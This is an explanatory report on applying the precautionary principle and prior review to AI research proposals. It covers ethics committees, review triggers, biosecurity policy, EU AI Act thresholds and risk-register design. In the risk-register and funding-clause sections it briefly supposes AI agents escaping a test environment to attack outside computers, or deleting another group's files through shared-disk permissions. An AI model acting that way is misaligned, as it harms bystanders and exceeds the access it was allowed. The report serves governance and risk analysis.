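# Precautionary and Prior-Review Requirements for AI Research Proposals

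## What the precautionary principle asks, and why AI proposals escape ordinary ethics review

The precautionary principle holds that scientific uncertainty about a serious possible harm is no reason to delay protective action. It dates back at least to German environmental law of the 1970s, and governments have since written it into environmental treaties and food and health policy. Some universities, funders and governments now apply it to research on artificial intelligence (AI). One of their tools is the precautionary clause, a condition in a funding call, grant agreement or ethics rule that requires protective steps before anyone has proven harm. Another is prior review, the examination of a project's risks before the work starts or the funding arrives. For example, a hospital committee does prior review when it reads the plan of a drug trial before the first patient enrols.

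Much of the debate concerns capability research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more. Training a model to write working software without a programmer's help is an example; testing whether that model hides its mistakes would be safety research. Two concerns come up repeatedly, societal risk and dual use. Societal risk is possible harm to people or institutions outside the study. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021), a paper on reviewing AI research at Stanford University, describes a system for keeping students enrolled that might learn to focus on the students who are easiest to keep and neglect those most likely to drop out. Research is dual use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. Another example in the paper is face recognition that works equally well on everyone, which would also help an authoritarian state track down dissidents.

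### Three statements of the principle

In June 1992, governments meeting in Rio de Janeiro adopted the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which lawyers and philosophers still quote. Under Principle 15, states should apply a precautionary approach widely, "according to their capabilities". Where serious or irreversible damage threatens, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" for putting off cost-effective protection of the environment. The duty is therefore limited to grave threats and to measures worth their cost, and a state with few means owes less than a rich one.

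Principle 17 of the same declaration comes closer to prior review. It requires an environmental impact assessment for proposed activities that are likely to do significant harm and that need a national authority's decision. It therefore specifies a trigger (the feature of a proposal that sends it to review), an examination and a decision-maker. Principle 15 specifies none of these, which is one reason people who cite it can agree on the principle but disagree about what a given applicant has to do.

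A much smaller, private meeting went further in January 1998. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), an American organisation, brought 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists to Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation. Their statement, which appears in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), drops the words "serious or irreversible", so any threat of harm to human health or the environment is enough. It also replaces a ban on one excuse for inaction with an instruction that "precautionary measures should be taken". The activity's proponent, not the public, bears the burden of proof. Decisions must be open and democratic, include the people who might be affected, and consider the option of not going ahead.

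SEHN justified shifting the burden of proof by arguing that regulators who relied on risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis gave new products the benefit of the doubt, and that victims then had the difficult task of proving which product had caused the damage. It concluded that those responsible for an activity should have to "vouch for its harmlessness", a standard that, taken literally, no experiment could meet.

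The European Commission had to administer the precautionary principle, and its version reflects that. The treaty then in force prescribed the principle once, for the environment, and did not define it. In April 1999 the Council, which represents the member states, asked for guidelines. The Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) supplied them.

The Commission put the steps in a fixed order. Officials first identify a potentially harmful effect. Scientists then evaluate the available data as completely as they can, noting at each stage how uncertain they are. The principle applies only if this evaluation leaves the risk undetermined. Whether to act is then a political decision, because it depends on how much risk a society will accept. Proper responses may include doing nothing, funding more research, or warning the public.

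If the authorities do act, their measures have to meet six conditions:

- they are proportionate to the level of protection that the authorities have chosen;
- they do not discriminate between comparable cases;
- they are consistent with measures already in place for similar risks;
- they rest on a comparison of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting;
- they remain open to revision as new data arrive;
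- they can assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence.

Proportionality rules out the pursuit of zero risk, though the European Commission allowed that a total ban is sometimes the only possible response. Precautionary measures are provisional but have no fixed end date. The Commission explained that a measure stays in place while the data are inconclusive and the risk is still too high to impose on society, and that research must continue in the meantime. Drawing on world trade rules for food safety, it added that authorities should not be able to use tight budgets or political priorities to excuse taking too long over the re-evaluation. A funder that adopted this scheme would owe applicants a programme of work that could show its restrictions are no longer necessary.

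European law already treated drugs, pesticides and food additives as dangerous until their makers had done the scientific work to show otherwise. The Commission wrote that authorities might place the same burden of proof on producers in other cases, but that this "cannot be made a general rule". The EU's official summary, EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, likewise leaves the matter to be decided case by case.

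### Weak and strong versions

Commentators often sort such texts into weak versions, in which uncertainty does not excuse inaction, and strong versions, in which the proposer must show that the activity is safe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* treats Rio as weaker than Wingspread, and the Commission's text falls between them, since it permits the strong rule for particular classes of product but does not make it a general rule. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2015), found no universally accepted definition, but reported that most experts do not think the principle by itself calls for bans or a reversed burden of proof. By that account, Wingspread, though often cited, is the outlier.

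Suppose a university group wants money to train an AI agent that finds security flaws in software. One reviewer worries that the agent could attack computers outside the laboratory, though nobody has shown that it would. Under a weak clause, the applicants cannot dismiss the worry because it is unproven, but the funder may consider it and still take no action. Under a strong clause, the applicants must produce evidence that they can contain the agent, and they do not get the money if their tests are inconclusive. The clauses differ in who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, as it often will be in a new line of research.

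Sandin, Peterson and colleagues (2002), in *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, think "weak" and "strong" are the wrong labels because the two versions differ in kind, not degree. They call Rio's wording argumentative because it restricts the reasons people may give in a debate, and Wingspread's prescriptive because it requires people to act. In their view, the argumentative version demands very little. It excludes only the argument from ignorance ("nobody knows that this is harmful, so leave it alone"), which logicians generally consider a fallacy anyway.

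One member of a grant panel can end a discussion by saying there is no evidence of harm, so a rule against that argument could change the outcome. But the rule would still give the panel nothing to write into the grant agreement.

### Sandin's four parts, and a clause rewritten

The grant agreement needs a prescriptive version of the principle. In 1999 Per Sandin, a philosopher at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, found that most prescriptive versions have four parts: if there is a threat, and knowledge of it is uncertain, then some kind of action follows, with some degree of force. Sandin and colleagues turn these parts into questions for whoever drafts the rule. What types of hazard does it apply to? What level of evidence, short of full scientific certainty, triggers it? Which measures does it cover? Are those measures mandatory or merely permitted?

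None of the three statements answers all four questions closely enough for a grant agreement.

| Statement | Threat | State of knowledge | Action | How binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations, 1992 | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Less than full certainty; no minimum | Cost-effective prevention | Bars one excuse for delay |
| SEHN, 1998 | Any harm to human health or the environment | Some causal links not fully established; no minimum | Precautionary measures, of no stated kind | Measures "should" follow; the proponent bears the burden of proof |
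| European Commission, 2000 | Dangerous effects on the environment or on human, animal or plant health | A scientific evaluation that leaves the risk undetermined | Anything from a research project to a ban, under six conditions | Authorities decide whether to act |

The column on knowledge has the least in it. Sandin and colleagues note that most versions of the principle set no minimum standard of evidence. They cite Sweden's 1985 chemicals legislation, which required a "reasonable scientific foundation", as a rare exception. Such phrases are imprecise, but courts interpret them all the time. A minimum standard also partly answers the objection that the principle, taken seriously, forbids everything. The column on threats matters because, as Sandin (2004) later argued, a precaution is always against something in particular, and people who call for one should say what it is.

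Consider, then, a clause that reads "applicants shall act with precaution". It has the force of an order and no content. The applicants with the security-flaw agent could claim to have complied by locking the laboratory door. A usable clause for their case might run as follows:

> The applicant must carry out all training and testing on a network with no outside connection, and the funder will not release money for training until the applicant has submitted results from a test of the network's isolation. This condition applies if the project will train a model to find or exploit flaws in software and there are specific grounds, from a pilot test, a published result or the written opinion of a qualified outside expert, to think that the model could attack computers outside the test environment. The funder will reconsider the condition whenever relevant new evidence appears, and at least once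 a year.

The threat is now one kind of damage from one kind of system. The evidence required is much weaker than proof but stronger than a hunch. One outside expert is enough, in line with the Commission's advice that authorities should take due account of a minority scientific view if its holders are credible. An inspector can check the action, and the money makes it enforceable. The last sentence is the Commission's condition of review.

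The more precise clause would not catch a project to build a highly persuasive chatbot, which the vague version at least loosely covered, so a funder has to write a clause for every threat it cares about. Someone also still has to judge whether the grounds are "specific", but the rewriting has confined discretion to a question that two reviewers could sensibly argue over.

### What research ethics committees examine

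Universities already employ people to review research in advance, and these reviewers would be a natural choice to apply such clauses. Research ethics committees, called institutional review boards (IRBs) in the United States, approve or reject studies before they begin, mainly to protect participants. They have had this power since the 1960s, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022). They can also withhold approval until researchers change a study's design. Their members generally come from the department or company whose work they review, and they judge proposals by legal and ethical principles that developed around biomedical experiments on people.

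Bernstein and colleagues trace the American rules on human-subjects research to the Belmont Report of 1979, which responded to abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment and named respect for persons, beneficence and justice as the principles of research. A federal regulation, the Common Rule, turned these principles into policy. Under the eCFR text of the rule, *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), as it stood in June 2026, federally supported studies that fall under the rule may not start until the institution has certified an IRB's approval, unless an exemption or waiver applies.

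All of this applies only if the research involves a human subject. The regulation defines one as a living individual about whom a researcher obtains information through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the researcher obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates. Information is private if the person could reasonably expect that nobody was observing or recording, or if they gave it for a specific purpose and could reasonably expect it not to be made public.

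Much AI research does not involve human subjects as ethics review defines them. Bernstein and colleagues report that boards such as Stanford's do not regard a study as human-subjects research if it is about an algorithm and not human behaviour. Training data seldom brings a study under review, because much AI research uses publicly available or repurposed datasets, which the Ada Lovelace Institute found that many current guidelines exempt. The exemption is open to dispute even if the committees' only aim is to protect individuals, because people who post in public have not thereby agreed to be studied, and others can sometimes identify people in an anonymised dataset. The Common Rule applies to research that federal agencies conduct, support or otherwise regulate, so a company that pays for its own model training will usually be outside it.

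A board's review is also limited when it does have jurisdiction. Under the federal rules that Bernstein and colleagues quote, a board "should not consider possible long-range effects" of applying a study's findings when it weighs the risks it is responsible for.

A team might train a language model to write political messages that change voters' minds. If the team scores the messages using only software, no IRB has to review the project. If it tests them on 300 volunteers, a board may check the volunteers' consent, how their answers are handled and any distress the messages might cause. But the board is not allowed to count against the study the chance that a campaign will later send such messages to millions of people, even though most readers of the proposal would probably think of that risk first.

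The exclusion has some justification. A committee assembled to judge consent forms has no special skill in forecasting politics, and if it could veto studies for their eventual influence, it would have considerable power over what anyone may find out. But the exclusion also means that the American rules make no one responsible for reviewing societal risks. Some institutions review these risks voluntarily. Microsoft's research division has run a broader ethics review since 2013, a practice that Bernstein and colleagues describe as unfortunately rare.

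### The Ada Lovelace Institute's study, and the years since

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, carried out its study of these committees with the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. The team reviewed the literature and held workshops and interviews with committee members and with researchers in AI ethics. This kind of evidence can identify difficulties, but it does not show how many risky projects get past review because of them.

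Ethics committee members often serve unpaid and lack the time or training to review an AI application fully, and researchers tend to see the committee as a compliance body. The principles that members apply assume a researcher dealing directly with a subject, so they fit badly when the researcher only handles data about strangers. Newer statements of AI ethics give little help because their drafters had in mind products rather than research studies. Projects that span several institutions may go through several committees with different standards. Companies have often kept their committees' procedures and decisions confidential and bound outside experts with non-disclosure agreements.

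The Ada Lovelace Institute found that ethics committees review a project before it starts, while many harms of AI research become evident only later, and that a single committee can hardly predict bias or misuse. Any prior review faces this difficulty, whoever conducts it. The Institute recommended reviewing high-risk projects more than once, for instance at data collection and again at publication. It also wanted committees to ask researchers for statements of broader societal impact, funders to make such statements a condition of a grant, and national bodies to write a successor to the Belmont principles. These proposals would add work for committees that the Institute had just described as overstretched, so they depend heavily on its final recommendation that institutions and funders pay for staff time and outside experts.

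Since 2022 American institutions have worked mostly on handling AI better within human-subjects research. Federal advice began to appear shortly before the Institute published, when SACHRP, an advisory committee to the US health department, approved *Considerations for IRB Review of Research Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2022) in July and a companion paper, *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022), in October. The department's Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which oversees IRBs, followed with a workshop whose programme, *The Evolving Landscape of Human Research with AI* (2024), covers only research involving humans. PRIM&R, a professional association for research ethics, recognised a gap in the guidance and joined 14 other institutions to draft checklists. One of their worksheets deals with the old question of when reusing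 data counts as human-subjects research.

Ethics review forms have changed more than the scope of review. Northeastern University's *New Form* (2025) prompts researchers who use AI in human-subjects studies to describe risks such as bias and hallucination (confident false output), but the university adds that the form does not change what reviewers expect. Eto, Miller, Lifson and colleagues (2026) write that traditional IRBs struggle to keep pace with AI in healthcare, and propose matching oversight to a project's maturity and its potential effect on people. Their proposal resembles the Ada Lovelace Institute's call for review in stages, but its purpose is still to protect human subjects.

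According to JD Supra's *In First Project, NACHRP—Successor to SACHRP—Tackles Oversight After ‘Unchecking the Box’*, the health department dissolved its advisory committee SACHRP, and OHRP lost its director and other staff after the Trump administration's layoffs and hiring freeze. Former SACHRP members have formed their own committee, NACHRP.

In Britain the study had a more direct effect on funding. UKRI, the national research funder, reported in *Embedding ethics in artificial intelligence research* that the project's recommendations had gone into the Responsible AI Programme of its arts and humanities council. However, UKRI announced this before the final report was out, and including recommendations in a research programme does not by itself change what any ethics committee may examine.

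US agency heads may require research that the Common Rule does not otherwise cover to comply with "some or all" of its requirements (eCFR). An agency could use this power to send AI proposals without human subjects to IRBs. Unless it also set aside the rule's instruction not to consider long-range effects, the IRBs would still have to disregard the proposals' societal risks. Stanford's reviewers avoided this problem by working outside the IRB system and tying the release of grant money to a separate review.

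## Deciding which AI proposals need review

A funder that sets up its own review, outside the ethics committees, must choose which proposals to send there. The rule it uses can miss hazardous proposals, or send reviewers so many harmless ones that they have little time for each.

### The arithmetic of a trigger

Suppose a funder receives 1,000 proposals, 10 of them hazardous, and its review trigger flags 80% of the hazardous proposals and 10% of the harmless ones. Reviewers then see 8 hazardous proposals and 99 harmless ones, while 2 hazardous proposals go unreviewed. Only about one in 13 flagged proposals is hazardous, because harmless proposals outnumber hazardous ones 99 to 1.

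The same 1,000 proposals give very different workloads under a tighter or looser trigger:

| Trigger | Hazardous proposals caught | Harmless proposals flagged | Total for reviewers | Hazardous proposals missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight: catches 50%, flags 2% of the rest | 5 | 20 | 25 | 5 |
| Original: catches 80%, flags 10% | 8 | 99 | 107 | 2 |
| Loose: catches 90%, flags 30% | 9 | 297 | 306 | 1 |
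| Review of everything | 10 | 990 | 1,000 | 0 |

Moving from the tight trigger to the original one adds 82 reviews and catches three more hazardous proposals, or about 27 reviews for each. Catching the next hazardous proposal takes another 199 reviews, and catching the last one takes another 694. Whether those 694 reviews are worth doing depends on what the missed project could do. They probably are if it could help start an epidemic, but probably not if it could produce a chatbot that works poorly.

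The table also assumes that reviewers recognise every hazard, which they will not. Suppose they have 428 hours, enough to spend four hours on each of the 107 proposals selected by the original trigger, but only 84 minutes on each of the 306 selected by the loose one. If they recognise three in four hazards when they read carefully and half when they hurry, they will identify 6 hazardous projects on average under the original trigger and 4.5 under the loose one. A funder that widens its trigger without hiring reviewers may therefore stop fewer hazardous projects.

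### Five kinds of trigger

Funders and governments have used or proposed several kinds of trigger, which differ mainly in who makes the decision.

| Trigger | Who decides | What it catches | What it misses | How an applicant could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every proposal in a scheme | The funder, once, when it sets the scheme up | Everything submitted to that scheme | Work with other funding; changes of plan after the award | Apply elsewhere, or describe the project vaguely |
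| The applicant's declaration | The applicant | Hazards that applicants recognise and admit | Hazards that have not occurred to them | Answer "no" |
| A list of topics | Whoever writes the list, then whoever matches the proposal to it | Known hazards, cheaply and fairly consistently | Anything new | Pick a neighbouring topic, or rename this one |
| A capability the project could produce | Experts who predict the results | Unfamiliar methods that lead to a feared result | Capabilities that nobody predicted | Promise modest results |
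| A computing threshold | A calculation, usually the developer's own | Very large training runs | Small specialised models; additions to existing ones | Stay just under the limit, or build on someone else's model |

Reviewing every proposal, as Stanford did for one grant programme, gives applicants no say in whether theirs is reviewed. The work of reviewing grows with the number of applications, so this approach suits small schemes better than national ones.

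Ethics committees review every study of people that is not exempt, and the World Health Organization's *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026) applies this approach to AI. It covers health research that analyses data with AI, uses AI as a research tool, or studies AI products that people will use or that are meant to influence their behaviour. Some of these studies may be exempt from committee review, or reviewed faster, if national law allows it and it is consistent with international guidelines. WHO's example is a study of publicly available data, or of behaviour observed in public, in which the researchers have anonymised or coded any information that could identify individuals or groups.

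Like the American rules on human subjects, this exemption depends on the data and hardly at all on what the AI might do. WHO accepts that many exempt studies still raise ethical concerns, and it names bias and hallucination as risks even when the data are public and anonymous. But it warns that AI lets researchers run so many studies so fast that giving ethics committees a wider remit could overwhelm them. It suggests that funders, health data hubs and the committees that control access to datasets could take on some of the oversight. A funder that accepted this suggestion could not treat an ethics exemption as evidence that a project is harmless.

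Applicant declarations take little time. Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, has a question about AI on its ethics form that an applicant can answer in a minute. Applicants know their own projects better than anyone, but they have a reason to answer "no", because a "yes" takes up more of their time and perhaps loses them the grant. Honest applicants can also answer "no" by mistake. WHO observes that AI health research has a low barrier to entry and attracts teams that may have no training in research ethics.

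### Listed agents and listed experiments

American life scientists have worked for more than a decade with lists, which leave the applicant less to judge. The most developed was the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024), which the White House science office issued in May 2024. It applied to federally funded research, and a project fell into its main category only if it met three conditions:

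- the project used a listed pathogen or toxin;
- experts would expect one of nine listed outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, resist treatment or escape detection;
- the university or the funder judged that someone could use the results, with little or no modification, to do significant harm.

According to CITI Program, a company that trains researchers in compliance, the policy raised the number of listed agents and toxins from 15 to 91. The list included the most dangerous classes of human pathogen but explicitly excluded some, including HIV and the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. The policy also defined "expect" to mean that experts saw a "non-trivial likelihood" of the outcome, which ruled out outcomes that were technically possible but highly unlikely.

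A researcher could check the first condition in minutes, because laboratories generally know which organisms they keep. The second took some expertise, and only the third required a broad judgement about misuse. The researcher made the initial assessment, a university committee confirmed or corrected it, and the funding agency verified the result. Covered experiments could not go ahead until the agency had approved a plan to reduce the risks.

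The second category covered the worst cases, pathogens that might cause a pandemic, and the policy defined it by description rather than by a list of names. It included any pathogen likely to spread widely and uncontrollably in people, and any that the project could be expected to turn into such a pathogen. Projects in this category also went to the agency's parent department.

The university's committee examined a proposal only after the agency had judged its scientific merit and was considering funding it. Reviewing merit first reduces the committee's workload. If 200 of the 1,000 hypothetical proposals passed merit review, and hazardous and harmless ones passed at the same rate, the original trigger would send reviewers about 21 proposals instead of 107. AI funders could use the same order of review without adopting the lists.

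The conditions applied to work with actual organisms and toxins. For computational models, including AI, the U.S. Government gave only voluntary guidance, which encouraged institutions to oversee research, regardless of funding source, that could produce models "directly enabling the design" of an enhanced pandemic pathogen or of a new biological agent or toxin. The federal policy did not require a group to seek review if it trained such a model but never handled a pathogen. Some institutions adopted their own rules. The Van Andel Institute's *Dual Use Research of Concern* (2025), an internal rule at an American biomedical institute, sets out how staff are to identify purely computational work of this kind.

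### What happened to the 2024 policy

The 2024 policy is no longer in force. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed an executive order against "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible. Two days later the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, announced in its *Implementation Update* (2025) that the order superseded NIH's implementation of the policy. The agency withdrew its instructions to grant holders, stopped accepting applications for such research and told researchers to check their existing projects for it. A replacement policy was due within 120 days, by early September 2025.

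The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) was released on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It formally replaces the 2024 policy and describes the change as a move from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach". It no longer lists specific agents, and covers any biological agent that can cause disease or other harm if the research could lead to one of seven outcomes and to "significant negative societal consequences". The government will not fund work that seeks or achieves such an outcome, or has a substantial risk of it. A single independent body reviews work that only might lead to one.

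Much of this is not yet in place. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice dated 28 July, keeps flagged projects on hold until the agency has its own requirements. The review body must be set up by 18 October 2026, and agencies' guidance is due by 17 November.

The change shows what can happen when a government drops a list. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that 40 projects the government paused in 2025 remain on hold. About half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and which doctors can treat. The 2024 list had excluded the tuberculosis bacterium by name, but the executive order had no list and therefore no exclusion. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter control of such research, told the feature's reporters that the new policy might prove too loose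 as well as too strict. In *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the health department's preparedness office (ASPR) calls the policy "a single, clear standard", but researchers who cannot tell in advance whether an experiment is allowed have reason to doubt that.

Because the definition is so broad, the policy relies heavily on the applicant's declaration, though its rules for declarations are stricter than those of most forms. Lead researchers must attest in writing whether their project meets the definition. The review body may audit up to 25% of the negative answers each year, and a false negative answer can lead to a loss of eligibility for federal life-science funding for up to five years.

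In the invented example, 893 proposals go unflagged, 2 of them hazardous. Auditing a quarter of them would mean reading 223 more proposals, with a 44% chance of finding at least one of the two. The audit would be useful mainly for making lying risky and giving the funder some idea of what its trigger misses, which it cannot learn from the flagged proposals. The penalties also push researchers who are unsure to flag their work or drop it, and both responses add to the burden of false alarms.

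The 2026 policy is less strict about computational research. It does not prohibit purely computational work, even work that designs new biological agents, unless a foreign country, institution or person of concern is involved. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make a computer-designed organism. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor work that combines biology and AI.

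### Why general-purpose AI fits lists badly

A list of pathogens works because each pathogen has a name and fairly stable properties. The Ebola virus is much the same from one laboratory to another, and few people work with it by accident. But a single language model can tutor children, write fraudulent emails and search software for flaws, so a reviewer who knows which model a project uses still knows little about what the project will do with it.

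Listing the outcomes does not solve the problem either, because making a model better at planning helps with almost everything, including most kinds of misuse, whereas making a virus more transmissible is a recognisable step towards a specific danger. In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) considered moving risk assessment to the start of AI projects, as ethics boards do. They thought this would be hard because much AI research develops "very general capabilities" that people can use for many purposes. They still expected early assessment to identify some lines of research not worth pursuing.

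A list of dangerous topics would miss a proposal to make language models better at carrying out long plans, tested on logistics puzzles, because the proposal mentions no weapon, computer attack or political campaign. The applicants could also truthfully declare that they intend no harm. Yet the resulting method might improve an agent that breaks into computers more than a small project on computer security would. A funder could add "long-term planning" to its list, but the list would then cover a large share of ordinary AI research, moving the funder towards reviewing everything.

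A list of topics that require review works better when the topics are narrow. An applicant and an official would usually interpret "models that design viruses" or "agents that exploit software flaws" the same way. China keeps a national list of research activities that need an extra expert review, some of them in AI. Such a list needs regular revision, and if it is published, applicants can also learn from it which words to avoid.

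### Predicting a capability

A funder can instead ask what the project might make possible, whatever its topic. For example, it might require review if experts see a non-trivial chance that the work will produce a system that can break into a well-defended network without human help. The planning project could then need review, as could a project using a method that no list mentions.

Biosecurity rules are moving the same way outside grant-making. Ram (2026) reports in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that an American standard for companies that sell made-to-order DNA is due to change on 13 October 2026. Until then, the companies look for sequences that resemble something on a government list. Afterwards, they must catch sequences whose function makes them dangerous. The guidance meant to make the new standard workable had not appeared by 2 October.

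Sellers of DNA can examine a sequence, but a grant reviewer has only a plan for a model that does not exist yet and must estimate how well it will work. Researchers often do not know this themselves, and reviewers who disagree cannot settle the question with a test. The trigger also gives applicants a reason to understate what their model will do, although grant applicants usually exaggerate. A team that wants funding without extra review can promise large scientific gains in general terms and say little about any particular ability.

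The definition of "expect" in the 2024 biology policy would help with part of this, because it has reviewers ignore remote possibilities without requiring them to be sure. A funder could add a few concrete abilities, each with a test that applicants could run on existing models. If a current model almost passes the test and the project aims to improve that kind of model, there is some evidence that the project will produce the ability.

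### Computing thresholds and the EU AI Act

Applying a computing threshold doesn't require this kind of prediction, because developers can estimate a training run's computation in advance. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. A common rule of thumb estimates the total by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) and the number of tokens (the fragments of text it trains on). By this rule, training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

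Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition or learning that it will, but does not need the Commission's approval to begin training. The developer may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing such risk. Developers of models classified as posing systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce their risks, secure them and report serious incidents.

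The Act also exempts most research. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A university model used only by researchers for their work would qualify, but a commercial chatbot does not become exempt just because a scientist uses it. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. This exclusion would cover a company building a persuasive chatbot in its laboratory, but not a trial of the chatbot on real voters.

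These exclusions make sense in a law that mainly regulates products, since requiring every experiment to be certified like a product for sale would stop a lot of harmless work. They also mean that a grant applicant's promise to comply with the AI Act covers very little of the research itself.

If a funder applied the 10^25 FLOP threshold to grant proposals, almost none would need review. A university model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens needs about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the threshold. A lower threshold would cover more proposals, but computing power measures the size of a training run and is a poor guide to its purpose. A small model trained on viral genomes might deserve review more than a large one trained to translate novels.

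A funder would also have to decide how to count the computing behind projects that start from an existing model. The applicants from the previous section, who want to build an agent that finds security flaws, might take a large model that a company has released and train it a little further. Their own computing would fall far below any plausible limit, but if the funder also counts the company's original training, every small study that adapts a large model would go to review.

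### Combining triggers

Since each kind of trigger has its own gaps, a funder may want to use more than one. It must then decide whether to review proposals that meet either trigger or only those that meet both. Suppose two triggers each catch 80% of hazardous proposals and flag 10% of harmless ones, and their errors are unrelated. Reviewing proposals that meet either trigger would catch 96% of the hazardous ones and flag 19% of the harmless ones. Reviewers would read about 198 of the 1,000 proposals and, on average, miss fewer than one hazardous proposal. If both triggers were required, they would read about 16 and miss between three and four.

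The 2024 biology policy covered a project only if it met all the policy's conditions. This kept the workload down but left out dangerous work with unlisted organisms. The AI Act is closer to a rule where meeting any one condition is enough, because the Commission can designate a model that falls below the computing threshold.

In practice, the errors will often be related. A topic list misses the planning project because it names no dangerous use, and its authors may answer "no" on the declaration for the same reason. Adding the declaration to the list would then catch fewer new hazards than calculated. A capability trigger would complement the list better because reviewers applying it would consider what other people could do with a general method.

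## Risk-assessment forms that applicants complete

Once a proposal triggers a review, the applicants usually write the account of its risks that the reviewers need. A common format is the risk register, a table with one row for each thing that could go wrong.

Suppose a university team wants to build AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, to rewrite the code that trains machine-learning models. An agent changes the code, trains a small model with it, tests the model and keeps the change if the score improves. The team plans 2,000 of these runs on the university's shared computing cluster. If the agents work, anyone who copies the method could train models faster and more cheaply, so this is capability research.

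### The eight fields

A full register has about eight fields, and applicants can fill in every one of them without telling the reviewers anything.

| Field | What applicants should state | An answer of little use |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | What could go wrong, and by what chain of events | "Misuse" |
| Who is affected | The people or institutions harmed, including outsiders | "Users" |
| Likelihood | How probable the harm is, over what period and on what evidence | "Low" |
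| Severity | How bad the harm would be if it happened | "Moderate" |
| Reversibility | Whether anyone could undo the harm, how fast and at what cost | "We will fix any problems" |
| Mitigation | What the team will do, and before which step | "We will follow best practice" |
| Person responsible | Who has the authority to stop the work | "The project team" |
| Remaining risk | What could still happen with the mitigation in place | "None" |

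The hazard field needs to describe a chain of events, because a mitigation has to break that chain. A reviewer can't identify a mitigation for "unsafe agent behaviour". If the entry reads "An agent runs short of storage and deletes another group's files, because it has permission to write to the shared disk", the reviewer can see that the remedy is to remove the permission.

The second field largely determines whether societal risk gets into the register. The code-rewriting project could affect the team, other users of the cluster, people who later rely on models trained with the altered code, and the public, if AI systems improve faster than anyone can make them safe. Applicants who list only the first two groups have assessed laboratory safety but left out societal risk.

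Reversibility deserves its own field because two equally severe harms can differ in how long they last. A cluster manager can restore deleted files from a backup, but nobody can take back a published method. The Rio Declaration likewise refers to "serious or irreversible" damage, which makes severity and irreversibility separate grounds for concern.

The last field describes the risk that remains after mitigation, which the funder accepts when it funds the project. Applicants often lower a risk's rating because they have listed a mitigation, even if no one has tested it. The field is useful only if they also explain how the mitigation could fail.

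### Multiplying likelihood by severity

Many risk registers have applicants rate likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the ratings. The funder may demand extra precautions if the product exceeds a threshold such as 12. The calculation is modeled on expected loss, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. This is a sound way to compare risks if the numbers are real probabilities and losses, but the ratings are only ranks, and multiplying them can give meaningless results.

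Suppose the ratings stand for these values:

| Rating | Likelihood during the project | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | £1,000 |
| 2 | 3% | £10,000 |
| 3 | 10% | £100,000 |
| 4 | 30% | £1 million |
| 5 | 90% | £10 million |

A 90% chance of losing £1,000 scores 5 × 1 = 5, and so does a 1% chance of losing £10 million, although the expected losses are £900 and £100,000. Ties like this are common, because the 25 possible pairs of ratings produce only 14 different scores. A risk with a smaller expected loss can also score higher than one with a larger expected loss. A 30% chance of losing £10,000 has an expected loss of £3,000 but scores 8, more than the 1% chance of losing £10 million.

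Adding the likelihood rating to twice the severity rating would fix this example. The losses of £900, £3,000 and £100,000 would then score 7, 8 and 11, which is the right order. This works because each step in severity multiplies the loss by ten and each step in likelihood multiplies the probability by about three, so one step in severity has about the same effect as two in likelihood. But the formula works only for this scale, and no formula is correct for the many forms that define their ratings with words such as "possible" and "major".

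The probabilities are harder to estimate. A university knows roughly how often its disks fail, but nobody has a record of how often a new kind of agent deletes other people's files. Pilot runs help less than applicants might expect. If an event never happens in *n* similar and independent runs, a standard rule of thumb puts the 95% upper confidence limit on its true rate at about 3/*n*. A team therefore needs about 300 clean runs before it can claim that an event happens in fewer than 1% of runs. If the team improves the agents halfway through, the earlier runs count for less.

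Applicants must also say what period or number of runs a probability covers. An event with a 0.1% chance in each run has about an 86% chance of happening at least once in 2,000 independent runs. Otherwise, two honest applicants could rate the same hazard 1 and 5 because one was considering a single run and the other the whole project.

With a threshold of 12, a hazard of severity 5 requires extra precautions if its likelihood is 3 but not if it is 2. On the scale above, the decision depends on whether the chance is 10% or 3%, and applicants can enter either figure in good faith for an experiment that nobody has tried.

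A hazard that nobody has thought of has no row on the form, so it adds nothing to the score. If reviewers rank proposals by total score or by the worst single score, a team that lists two minor hazards will look safer than a team that lists nine, even if the second team's list is longer only because it thought harder.

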